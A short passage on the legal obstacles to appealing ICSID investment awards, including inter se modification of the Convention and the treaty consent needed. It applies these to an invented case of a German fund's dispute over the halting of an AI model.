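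Even a finished statute would not automatically open ICSID awards to appeal, because the ICSID Convention prohibits appeals and every member would have to ratify an amendment. UNCITRAL's *Updated Note on a Potential Inter Se Modification of the ICSID Convention* (2026), which ICSID prepared, therefore examines whether willing states could change the rules among themselves, but takes no position on whether this would be lawful. Both sides in a dispute would also have to consent to the appeal tribunal, so states would need to add that consent to their investment treaties. In the invented case, the German fund's dispute could then go through the AI review body, an investment tribunal and an appeal. The investment tribunal and the appeal would decide only who paid for the halt, probably long after the model was obsolete.
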